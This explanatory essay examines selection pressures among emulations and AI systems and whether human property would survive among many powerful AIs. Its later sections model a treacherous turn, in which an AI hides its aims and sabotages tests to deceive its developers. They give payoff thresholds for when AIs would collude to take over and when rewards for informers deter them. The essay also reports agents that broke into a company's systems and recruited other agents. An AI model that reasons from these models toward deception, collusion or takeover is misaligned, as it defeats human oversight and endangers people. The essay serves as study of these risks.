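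Bostrom gave three reasons not to rely on display to preserve activities people value, such as music. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, but emulations reproduce by copying. Second, emulations may be able to prove their abilities with fewer resources. Lenders already prefer a bank statement to an expensive watch as evidence of wealth, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most showing off unnecessary. Third, display can be worthless in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their own wealth, and future minds might compete in a similar way rather than through music.

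### How a small advantage takes over

Bostrom called agents that keep consciousness and pursue such activities for their own sake **eudaemonic agents**, from the Greek word for flourishing. He distinguished two ways other agents could outcompete them. The eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but hold an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He thought even the second outcome would be a disaster, because most of the resources in the universe would go to waste.

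A simple calculation shows how the second outcome comes about. Suppose two lineages each earn 3% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything. The other spends a third of its income on things it enjoys, so it grows at 2%. If p is the share of the faster lineage, g is the gap between the two continuous growth rates, and p₀ is the share at the start, then

p ÷ (1 − p) = [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] × e^(g·t)

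To go from 1% to 99% of the total, the faster lineage must raise this ratio from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. With a gap of one percentage point in annual growth rates, that takes ln(9,801) ÷ 0.01, or about 919 years. If growth could last that long, the slower lineage would become about 96 million times richer, but its share of the total would fall to 1%, leaving it almost irrelevant.

A lineage that copies itself 1% faster than its rival gains one extra doubling for every hundred the rival completes. To grow from 1% to 99% of their combined population, it needs about 13.3 more doublings than the rival, which takes about 1,330 of the rival's doublings. Faster copying shortens this process.

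| Time to double | Time for a 1% faster lineage to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 25 years | about 33,000 years |
| 1 year | about 1,300 years |
| 10 days | about 36 years |
| 1 day | about 3.6 years |

No economy could supply hardware for 1,330 doublings, which would multiply a population by a number with some 400 digits. Population shares can keep shifting after total growth stops, since every new copy then displaces an old one. However, the speed of the shift would depend on how often hardware changes hands rather than on how fast software can copy itself. Owners who never had to give up their hardware could halt the shift.

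### Why Bostrom doubted that markets would help

Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect eudaemonic agents. The case for relying on the market is that people can pay for eudaemonic lives if they value them, and that we do not normally tax investment to ensure that some people still take holidays.

The first is theft, in which powerful competitors might seize property outright or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expected them to lose more than they gained because they would be less productive. Even perfect enforcement of property rights would not cover the resources of space, which nobody owns yet.

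Owners who keep all their property could also see their values change, losing their taste for play or having descendants without it. Copying errors are easy to catch because software can check each copy against the original, but new abilities, experience and contact with other minds could alter a person's values in ways that no such check would detect. Bostrom suggested a safety pact as a partial remedy, in which an emulation would give a trusted copy the authority to reverse a change to itself if the change turned out badly. The emulation would grant this authority before making the change.

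His third reason is that the survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they help pay for it. Suppose this survival is worth $100 to each of a million people, and a fund that could guarantee it costs $50 million. Everyone would be better off if each person paid $50. But no single contribution decides whether the fund succeeds, so each person has reason to keep the money, and the fund fails even though everyone wanted it to succeed.

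### Why he thought only a singleton could control evolution

Bostrom considered preventing dangerous types from appearing, but thought this hopeless as a main strategy. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. Stopping every such type from arising later might require a static society that bans experiment and personal growth.

Bostrom preferred to change what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise human-like minds, so that companies outsource only where it brings the largest gains. It would only need to stop other types of agent from taking over the resources that eudaemonic agents depend on. It would not need to eliminate them, since mindless robots could be very useful to the minds that own them.

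Bostrom argued that one country could not keep up such a policy alone. If it taxes outsourcing and its neighbour does not, the neighbour grows faster, and the selection that the first country suppressed at home continues between countries. The first country might foresee this and drop its policy long before its neighbour overtakes it. A singleton has no external competitors, so it can be less productive than possible without being overtaken.

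By Bostrom's own distinction, growing more slowly does not by itself mean that a country cannot survive. Its share of world wealth shrinks, but it loses what it already has only if others can take it. If it can defend its territory, it may keep its eudaemonic way of life in a small part of a much larger economy. Bostrom would still count the loss of everything outside its borders as a disaster. His argument therefore gives more support to the claim that only a singleton can prevent the loss of most of the universe's resources than to the claim that only a singleton can preserve anything valuable.

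A singleton need not have a single ruler. A treaty among all major powers to tax outsourcing could qualify if it were strong enough to last. Bostrom warned that creating a singleton to avoid one danger could increase the danger of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

### Willing servants and temporary copies

Bostrom restated the argument ten years later in "Life in an algorithmic economy", the middle part of chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 18*, he gave more attention to the lives that digital workers would lead before any final loss of consciousness. If these workers have moral standing, their welfare may matter more than that of biological humans, because there would be so many more of them.

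Bostrom thought copied workers might live much like slaves even if nobody legally owned them, and that employers might select for minds that like living this way. One participant in the discussion thought it far-fetched that employers would select for workers who would donate all their earnings, because subsistence wages leave little to donate and an employer need only find people willing to be copied at low pay. Another answered that such people would be easy to find, since an egoist might not care at all what happens to a copy. This participant added that once wages had fallen, some people would also accept experiments on their own minds to avoid starving.

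Copying also makes it convenient to delete workers. A firm with an urgent deadline could make a thousand copies of its accountant, run them for an afternoon and switch them off when the accounts are finished. In one sense the firm would have killed a thousand people, but the original accountant would survive, lacking only the copies' memories of that afternoon. Whether this is terrible or trivial depends on whether a person survives as long as some copy does, which is not an economic question.

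Bostrom left open whether efficient work would be pleasant. Selection would favour people who enjoy working, and emulations would have no injuries to make them miserable. But people today often dislike their work, and evolution may have given us happiness for purposes that no longer matter to an emulation. Competition might produce a lot of happiness or a lot of anxiety, depending on whether cheerful or anxious workers are more productive.

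In the extreme case, nobody is left to be happy or anxious. Bostrom imagined an advanced civilisation full of economic and technological marvels, with nobody there to benefit, which he called "a Disneyland with no children".

### Whether the workers would agree

Hanson thought people were too quick to condemn an emulation economy. He compares such critics to parents who want to disown their children for betraying the family's values, in a passage that Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 18*. Disowning a child may sometimes be right, he argues, but a sensible parent first finds out how the child lives and whether the betrayed value was fundamental. Foragers often despised how farmers lived, and farmers often despised the ways of industrial society. An emulation's life might be as far from ours as ours is from a farmer's, so Hanson thinks we should try to see that life as an emulation would.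 He tells anyone who still rejects these descendants after careful study, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

In the discussion, Hanson also denied that low pay amounts to slavery. He argued that most humans who ever lived were poor but did not live as slaves. Emulations might have to work long hours, he said, but they need not feel pain, hunger, cold or illness, and their virtual surroundings could be luxurious at almost no cost. A critic replied that workers indifferent to luxury would displace any who found it distracting. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not distract too much, but thought this still left room for plenty of comfort.

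This is a serious reply to the second of Bostrom's worlds. A worker who finds the eighth decimal place absorbing might be living well, and we might pity them only because we would hate the job. But workers' own reports are harder to use as evidence when the economy selects for willingness, because many will report contentment whether or not we should have created minds like theirs. The reply does not apply to the world of mindless outsourcers, which has no conscious residents whose point of view we could study.

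### Competing now and enjoying the results later

In reply, Carl Shulman accepts most of the reasoning about selection but denies that eudaemonic agents must lose. He imagines two civilisations that begin to colonise the universe at the same time from neighbouring stars. The Locusts want only to expand, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts if they put off happiness until there is nothing left to claim.

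Waiting until the end to create happy lives would put a self-copying probe at very little disadvantage. The probe already carries engines, shielding, factories and an enormous store of data. Instructions to create those lives might add a billionth to the data and slow the probe by about a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than the effects of chance. In the earlier calculation, a lineage with an advantage of one part in a trillion would need about 13 trillion doublings to go from 1% to 99%.

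Shulman's argument depends on the race having an end, because with unlimited free resources even a tiny delay would eventually decide the outcome. In our universe, cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, which limits how long selection can act. Digital copies can also correct their errors, so the instructions need not decay on the way. Hanson agreed that a patient group could keep a large part of the final resources if it controlled a large part of the initial frontier, but he said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Programming a probe to have self-control may be easier than finding people who have it.

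When eudaemonic powers cut back on play to keep up, Bostrom would therefore see an early stage of the disaster, while for Shulman it can be saving, as long as the powers eventually get to spend what they saved. They may never get to on a crowded planet where rivals bid for the same hardware every month, but they might in space, if each civilisation can hold what it has claimed without spending everything on defence. Under those conditions, much of value would survive without a singleton, which is an exception to Bostrom's claim.

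### From possible to necessary

Scott Alexander made a stronger version of Bostrom's argument in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). He was fairly sure that once minds can edit themselves and each other, harsh Malthusian competition "necessarily" removes everything that is not as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. Over the first million years or so, some agents might forgo some wealth on principle, but they would die out. After that, economic law would fix every agent's behaviour so completely that an outside observer might mistake the economy for a strange kind of physics.

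Alexander hedged the essay heavily, describing its second half as material for a science fiction story and saying he thought a singleton more likely than a multipolar world. He also found some hope in the comparison with physics. Patterns in the economy might begin to copy themselves, as patterns in chemistry once did, and eventually evolve into new creatures with minds. These creatures would be no more aware of the agents that make them up than we are of our molecules.

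Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* supports a similar conclusion with a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands no longer had to infect anything or build a protective coat, so the shortest, fastest-copying ones took over. After 74 generations, a genome of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220. Sotala expects technology to free human minds from their old constraints in the same way, and he doubts that a singleton could stop the process.

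The RNA lost about 95% of its length because the dish supplied everything it had once worked for. In an economy, a mind has to keep whatever helps it earn a living, which could include curiosity, trust and the ability to get on with colleagues. The experiment shows that selection can quickly discard complex features once they become useless, but not which human features would become useless. Alexander's claim that the loss would "necessarily" happen requires much stronger assumptions than Bostrom's claim that it is possible. Nearly all human features would have to become useless, competition could never end, and no owner could be safe from it.

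### Selection among AI systems

Bostrom's workers begin as copies of people, but the same argument about selection applies to any AI that others copy or imitate. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made this case in detail in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three, because companies and armies will want different systems for different purposes, developers build new models out of old ones, and customers will drop less useful models.

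Hendrycks argues that the AIs that spread most will tend to be selfish, meaning only that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a less scrupulous rival tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI will tend to earn more because it has all of the first one's options and some others. A company can also easily switch off an AI it hardly depends on, but not one that runs its daily operations, so the AI that is harder to remove survives even if it never wanted to. Because AI generations could eventually last minutes, Hendrycks thinks such differences could add up very fast.

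Bostrom feared an economy in which nobody is left to benefit, while Hendrycks worries mainly that humans will lose control to AIs that have little regard for them. Their remedies are more alike. Hendrycks wants nations and companies to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to reduce competition. He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs and humans that unites against any member trying to seize power. The group would fail if one agent were stronger than all the others together, and the result would be catastrophic if its AIs turned on the humans.

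The strongest objection to Bostrom's argument is that people have so far controlled how AI systems are selected. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that animals became selfish because they competed for resources, while developers select AI for being useful. That makes AI submissive, even sycophantic, instead of domineering. The comparison with domestic animals is fair, since nobody expects sheepdogs to evolve into wolves while farmers choose which ones breed. The objection also fits *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which identifies training as the most prominent selection pressure on today's leading systems. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model to score better on a set objective. Developers and users add further pressure when they replace models after release, and this pressure could grow.

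But human selection rewards whatever pleases the people doing the selecting, which may differ from what is good for them. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that lowered emissions during official tests but not on the road. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats AI development as this kind of selection, to study whether testing can favour deceptive beliefs across a whole population of models. Each model is represented as a collection of beliefs, and test results influence which models contribute to the next generation.

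In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the MIT economists Lo and Zhao (2026) model when selection would favour AI that helps people. Each AI either spends some of its resources on a service to humans or uses everything to copy itself. Helping humans in general gives a line of AIs no advantage, because its competitors benefit just as much from human prosperity. Helping is an advantage only if people reward the AIs that helped them. Related AIs share software and hardware and may all fail together, and people can then choose to restore the ones that served them well. Helping therefore acts as insurance, since it uses up resources in normal times but makes a line more likely to be restored after a breakdown.

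This protection disappears if AIs learn to restore themselves, or if people stop distinguishing helpful AIs from the rest. The second failure resembles Bostrom's point about public goods, because checking AIs takes effort but benefits everyone. Without targeted rewards, the share of helpful AIs falls quickly. If helping reduces growth by 5% in each AI generation, and 50 AI generations fit into one human generation, then the ratio of helpers to other AIs falls to 0.95^50, or about 8%, of its starting value after one human generation. At that rate, helpers would fall from 99% to 1% of the population in fewer than four human generations.

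Punishment can replace rewards only within limits. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and inspectors misjudge one AI in ten. Cutting the growth of AIs judged selfish by between about 12% and 56% makes real help the most successful strategy. Open selfishness does better if the penalty is smaller, and pretending does better if it is larger, because mistaken punishment then slows genuine helpers too much. Lo and Zhao point out that these thresholds are conditions in a theory, not forecasts, and nobody yet knows how to estimate the quantities behind them.

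Chassang (2026) asks in *Interactive Alignment* whether AIs could keep one another helpful without any human control. In his simulation, language models run farms that grow hops or barley and must trade to brew beer. Each farm decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in taking over other farms. A short written constitution guides these choices, and the farm may revise it after each round. A farm that sends away half its beer has only half as much to invest as one that keeps everything, so selection favors farms that send less.

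Selfish farms soon replaced those whose constitutions required only sharing. Sharing lasted longer when farms also refused to trade with others that did not share, but it still eventually collapsed. The most durable constitution was pragmatic. Its farms shared with humans and boycotted selfish farms only when they were in a large majority, and otherwise put their own survival first. Chassang assumes that every farm can read its trading partner's constitution, which makes cheating much harder than it might be in practice.

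He also notes that a real incident differed from his model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Official reports do not suggest that the agents used what they gained to make more copies of themselves. Instead, agents seem to have persuaded others to join in. An idea can spread through a population this way without waiting for its members to reproduce, which would make selection faster than in any of the calculations above.

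Chassang's farms have no central authority, but when nearly all of them enforce the same rule by refusing to trade with offenders, they come close to the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom counted as a kind of singleton. If such a code proved stable, controlling evolution would still require nearly everyone to enforce the same rule, but it would not require a world government or a supreme machine.

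## Whether human property would be safe among many powerful AI systems

People whose labour is worth nothing can still live well on land, shares and savings, as long as nobody takes these assets. In the main argument of *Superintelligence*, the single AI takes everything because nobody can stop or punish it. If there are many AIs, one that steals might lose the cooperation of the others. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether this would protect humans.

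Hanson and Yudkowsky held the Foom Debate online in late 2008 and argued about it again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky thought one AI could improve itself largely unaided and leave every competitor behind. Hanson expected improvements to spread among many projects that copied from and traded with one another, so that none got far ahead. Their disagreement matters for property because many AIs living alongside one another need some way to settle who owns what, while an AI without competitors has no use for courts or contracts. In the years after the debate, both men wrote about how such AIs would treat human owners.

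### Hanson's argument from law

In 2009, Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots of low status. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts would accept very capable robots but mostly agreed it was very important to give them the right values. Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that both groups had missed the main point.

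Hanson compared the problem to choosing a new country. Someone who has to emigrate would look for cheap goods, demand for their skills, and little theft or violence. They would not look for a nation of short, stupid and sickly people, or study surveys of national values. While AIs are about as capable as people, he would want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once AIs are vastly more capable, humans will be more like retirees, with few skills to sell, so they will depend mainly on their neighbours respecting their property.

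Retirees benefit from laws that working people need themselves. Courts enforce a deed whether or not the owner has a job, and if the police ignored thefts from pensioners, everyone else would feel less sure of their own savings. Assadi applies this reasoning to AIs in *The Case for AI Property Rights*. If expropriation became normal, each AI would risk losing its own property, so an AI might leave humans alone even when it could easily rob them. Hanson expected the universe to become so rich that humans' "retirement income" would buy them a comfortable but not central place in it.

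Hanson made this forecast on the condition that AIs use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans. Much of the later disagreement is about whether they would.

One reader objected that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can give them other values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* adds that shared values would be far better than trade, since an economy devoted to pleasing you would give you much more than you could buy from it. Both points are fair, but people who can reliably build such AIs have little need for Hanson's argument. It matters most if engineers fail to instill these values and the AIs obey the law only out of self-interest.

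### What comparative advantage leaves out

Even without appealing to law, some people expect trade to protect humans, because comparative advantage lets the less capable side gain from it too. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example. A human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. If the human makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, they get twice as much food as they could have made with the same energy. The AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make.

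Any price between one and four hamburgers per video benefits both sides. Below one, the human would rather cook, and above four, the AI would rather make its own video. But Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gains. Suppose the human has enough energy to make two videos a day and needs three hamburgers a day to live. At two hamburgers per video they get four and survive, but at 1.2 they get only 2.4 and eventually starve, even though each trade makes them better off than cooking would. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point, and *AGI will not make labor worthless*, which is generally optimistic about jobs, accepts it.

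A human who owns no energy is even worse off, because they must compete with the AI to buy it. The AI could turn 10,000 joules into 2,000 hamburgers, while the human could earn at most four hamburgers from the same energy. Someone who owns energy would therefore do better to stop making videos and sell the energy.

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argued that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once people had cars, and gave Europeans no reason to leave Native Americans their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes his observation that the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on. Settlers could therefore gain more by taking the land than by trading with its owners.

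### When taking pays more than trading

In the hamburger example, swapping hamburgers for cat videos saves the AI 10 joules. If it instead takes the human's 10,000 joules, enough to make 500 cat videos, it gains a thousand times as much, provided there is no penalty. The AI would also gain little by buying the energy in a competitive market, since it would have to pay nearly as much as the energy was worth.

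Suppose now that seizing the energy costs the AI 1,000 joules, and that the AI gains 1,000,000 joules from its dealings with other AIs. After a theft, some of them may trust it less, or the courts they all rely on may work less well. If it loses a share q of those gains, taking is better than trading only if

10,000 − 1,000 − 1,000,000 × q > 10

| Share of gains from other AIs lost (q) | Net gain from taking, in joules | Gain from trading, in joules |
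|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 10 |
| 0.9% | 0 | 10 |
| 2% | −11,000 | 10 |

The answer changes when q reaches just under 0.9%. An AI that depends heavily on trade with other AIs could therefore leave humans alone to avoid even a small loss, so Hanson's argument does not require AIs to like humans or be outraged by theft.

However, the result depends on how much the AI can take. If it robs a thousand such people at once, it gains 10 million joules and spends 1 million. It would still be 8 million ahead if every other AI then refused to deal with it. So the legal order protects humans better when their property is a small part of the economy, as it may become if AI wealth grows faster than human capital income. The early years would be more dangerous, because humans would still own nearly everything.

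A small share is not necessarily safe either. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so if the Sun's whole output were worth $170 billion, Earth's share would be worth about $77. Yudkowsky argued that comparative advantage does not imply that Earth could produce more with that sunlight than a superintelligence could. A superintelligence would have a commercial reason to take it if doing so cost less than $77.

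### Why AIs might exclude humans at little cost

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that an AI could steal from humans with almost no harm to its dealings with other AIs. Two AIs could agree that each owns what it holds and that neither will touch the other's property without a deal. They would not also have to agree that humans own most of the Earth. One AI would not consider another a thief for robbing humans, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hen.

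Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that AIs may have ways to establish trust that humans lack. People judge whether a stranger is honest partly by how the stranger treats others, because they cannot look inside one another's heads. AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can verify their intentions, or jointly build a third AI that both of them trust. An AI that can check directly whether a partner will keep its agreements has little reason to care how that partner treats humans. Humans could not take part in these arrangements, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

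Mutual inspection addresses the worry about dishonest partners better than it addresses Assadi's worry about being next, because an AI may know exactly what its partners intend and still not know how strong it will be in ten years. Today's most capable AI may soon be obsolete, so it has reason to want a rule that protects weak owners, just as young workers have reason to want secure pensions. But a rule that protected obsolete AIs and excluded humans would serve it equally well, provided that other AIs would not later change the rule to exclude it too.

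To argue that human ownership would not last, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property. The mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the people have to obey. Nobody can say when this arrangement will end, but it is easy to predict that the people will end up with nearly all the power. The analogy is a good reason to doubt that humans could keep most of the world's wealth without being able to defend it. It is a weaker objection to Hanson's picture, in which humans keep a modest income in an economy that AIs run.

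### Where AIs would draw the line

Hanson also used animals as an example, writing that people do not like wild animals much because the animals do not obey laws and are hard to form productive relationships with. Both sides therefore accept that a legal order can leave out creatures that cannot take part in it, but Hanson thinks humans would be more like retirees, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to hens, mice and dodos.

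Unlike dodos, humans can sign contracts, keep promises and go to court, and AIs may start out under laws that humans wrote. This gives humans a better claim to inclusion, but AIs might have different ideas about what can be owned. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) gives the example of farmers who regard free-roaming sheep as their property and foragers who are likely to treat the same sheep as unowned until someone kills them. AIs might likewise respect ownership of computers and power stations but treat a human's field as empty land.

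Powerful groups have sometimes kept the peace among themselves while excluding a weaker one. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided newly found lands between them without asking the people who lived there. European settlers in North America took Native American land without having to abolish the courts and deeds that protected property rights among themselves.

Few European fortunes depended on Native American land titles, however, whereas contracts throughout an AI economy could depend on human property claims. Suppose a pension fund owns 40% of a company that runs power stations. One AI has lent the company money, and another has insured the loan. If somebody cancels the pensioners' shares, the AIs have to settle who now controls the company. This may put the loan and the insurance in doubt, so the lender and the insurer have reason to oppose the seizure or demand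 compensation. If humans mostly own houses and farms that no AI has lent against, AIs could take them with much less disruption.

Emulations could also make exclusion harder. If an economy contains millions of copied people and software assembled from parts of their minds, AIs would have to decide which of them count as human. Trained AI systems, which were never human, would be easier to separate from humans.

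Human survival also depends on things that nobody owns, such as the atmosphere. An AI could respect every deed and bank account and still make the planet too hot to live on. Property law would then protect humans only if it also allowed them to stop the damage or charge for it.

### Making peace worth more than victory

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, focuses on the period when humans and AIs can still seriously harm each other. It starts from the fact that companies legally own their AIs. A company has reason to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and its resistance gives the company and perhaps the government more reason to act against it.

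Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. For example, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4, and its victim gets 0. Attacking then gains a side 1 point whether the other side is peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0).

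Threatening an AI with legal penalties would not help much, because the AI already expects humans to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. Humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AIs became more capable, and it would benefit AIs only at humans' expense. A contract between the two sides not to destroy each other would be no better, since the side that was destroyed could not sue for breach.

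Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI could, for example, provide a cure for cancer in return for computing power. Courts could enforce an ordinary deal like this, and both sides would gain from it. Over time, they argue, the gains from billions of such deals would make peace worth far more than victory.

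In the numerical example, suppose trade adds 5 to each side's payoff from peace. Peace is then worth 8 if the other side is also peaceful, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If r is the chance that the other side will be peaceful, peace is the better choice when

8r > 4r + (1 − r)

so r must be above 20%. If trade adds only 2, r must be above 50%, and if it adds less than 1, attacking is always better. Trade can therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it, and it may stop working if AIs no longer need much from humans.

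Salib and Goldstein think humans may have something to offer for longer than many people expect, because humans may remain better at some valuable tasks, and comparative advantage may keep trade worthwhile even when they no longer are. They do not claim that economic rights would remove the danger. In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), an AI safety podcast, Assadi said that their proposal assumes AIs will still want to employ humans for jobs such as maintaining data centres. His own argument relies on AIs wanting their own property to be secure, so it could still work after human labour had lost its value.

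### Rivals who compete for human output

Rivalry among AIs might also protect humans, who could leave an AI that takes too much. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines several superintelligences that are too strong for any human government to punish. Each controls its own territory and cannot rob the others. If one of them takes all the zinc that humans own, they will move part of their production to the territory of a rival that takes less. It may therefore prefer to "skim", taking only as much as it can without driving people away.

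Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it steals everything, s what it gets in each later year after people leave, and T what it gets each year by skimming. Let δ be the value it places on income a year from now, as a fraction of the same income today. Skimming is at least as good as stealing if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI will skim if δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects superintelligences to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. At δ = 0.9, skimming forever has a present value of 300, compared with 190 for stealing. Humans survive but lose part of their output every year, so their property is not secure in the ordinary sense.

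Thompson derives the same inequality when there is only one AI and people have nowhere to flee. A ruler who takes everything discourages people from producing more, so a patient ruler would tax them instead. Competition between AIs may lower the tax, but in both cases an AI refrains from taking everything because it wants future human output.

This reason disappears if the AI can run the mines itself. If it could earn 40 a year from them without humans, stealing them would be better than skimming 30 a year, however patient the AI is. Thompson argues that the AI would have better uses for its processing power than making zinc, but it would need little of that power if it could build cheap machines to do the work. Humans also cannot take a mine or a farm with them when they flee.

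Thompson suggests that even if an AI needed nothing from humans, they could pay it to reduce its pollution. This would work only if humans had something the AI wanted and both sides could define and enforce the agreement. If humans had no output to trade, they would again depend on property that the AI could take.

### If one of the AIs cares about humans

Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a story with one dominant AI, called Sable. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they say they chose this partly because it is their best guess about what would happen and partly to keep the story simple. They compare AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 more but explodes if each produces 1.02. One AI could likewise cross an important threshold slightly before its competitors and become far more powerful. They do not think having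 several AIs would change the ending, because a group could also take power from humans.

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* argues that AIs smart enough to matter would probably collude, which would weaken any attempt to use their rivalry to protect humans.

They allow an exception if one of the AIs already cares about humans. With many AIs, this could be much more likely. Suppose there are 100 AIs and each has an independent 2% chance of caring about people in the right way. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. But if developers train them all by similar methods, they may all fail in the same way. In the extreme case, where either all of them care or none do, the chance is still only 2%. A caring AI would also need enough wealth or power to support humans itself or to make their safety a condition of its cooperation.

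If no AI cares about humans, we cannot tell from rivalry among AIs alone whether human property would be safe. The warning holds without a single victor only if AIs can exclude humans easily and without weakening the rules that protect the AIs' own property. Present AI systems provide little direct evidence about this because they do not legally own property. Humans might also lose their wealth without open theft if the institutions that protect it gradually stopped serving them.

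## Whether rival AI systems would check one another or combine against humans

An AI that respects human property today may do so only until it no longer has to. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this the **treacherous turn**. While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and it cooperates better as it gets smarter because it understands more clearly what its makers want to see. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and pursues its own final goals. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of good goals, since a friendly AI and a hostile one that wants to be released would behave the same way.

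Bostrom thought experience could mislead developers. If each smarter generation of AI causes fewer accidents than the last, developers will reasonably conclude that intelligence makes AI safer. But the pattern could hold until a system is smart enough to gain by deceiving them. He also described an AI that does not mind being shut down, because it expects its makers to build a successor with similar goals. Such an AI might malfunction on purpose so that its makers draw the wrong lesson and trust the successor more.

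In Bostrom's version, the AI that strikes goes on to form a singleton, but an AI with rivals can have the same reason to hide its aims. Suppose success is worth 100 to an AI, failure 0, and continued obedience 10. The AI gains by acting once its chance of success is above 10%, and until then it does better to hide its aims. Rivals may lower that chance and may also be harder to fool than humans. However, the AI could reveal its plans to them and ask them to join. An AI with a 2% chance on its own might belong to a group with a 70% chance, and the group's chance is the one to compare with the 10% threshold.

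### Five AIs and an informer

Suppose five AIs can take over only if all of them take part. Success is again worth 100, but they have separate goals and divide the prize equally, so each gets 20. Obedience is still worth 10 to each of them. An AI joins only if 20 times the chance of success is more than 10, so that chance must be above 50%.

If humans give an extra 8 to any AI that reveals the plot, staying out and informing is worth 18, and the plot must have a 90% chance of success before joining is worthwhile. The reward has much less effect if the five are copies that share a single goal. They do not care which copy holds the prize, so they compare the full 100 with the 58 that all five would earn together if one informed (50 plus the reward of 8).

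| Who decides | Value of success | Value of the alternative | Success must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Each of five partners, no reward for informing | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Each of five partners, informer earns 8 more | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Five copies with one goal, informer earns 8 more | 100 | 58 | 58% |

Raising the reward to 10 would stop the five separate partners from ever joining, because informing would then be worth as much as certain success. Stopping the copies this way would take a reward of 50.

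The example assumes that the AIs are indifferent to risk, know their chances, and keep their promises to share. It also assumes that humans always believe an informer and stop the plot in time. If humans believe only half of all informers, and the rest keep their 10, the reward is worth 4 on average and the bar for separate partners falls from 90% to 70%. If humans believe every informer but three AIs are enough to take over, each of the three gets a third of the prize and the bar is 54%, although the two left out could earn the reward by informing if they found out.

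Obedience may also be worth less than 10. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month might value obedience at only 2, which lowers the bar with an informer's reward to 50%. The AIs' goals may also conflict less than the equal division suggests. If they find a compromise that each values at 60, the bar is 30%. But an AI that expects its partners to cheat it out of its share half the time values success at only 10, and would rather inform however likely success is.

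The number of AIs that can inform also matters. Suppose the plot has a 70% chance of success and humans have made their offer to only one of the five AIs. The other four can promise that AI 26 of the 100, which is worth about 18.2 at those odds, more than the 18 it would get for informing. They keep 18.5 each, worth about 13, which is still better than obedience. If all five can inform, the plotters cannot promise everyone enough, because together they would need 90 and the prize is worth only 70 on average.

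### Alliances that shift and alliances that bind

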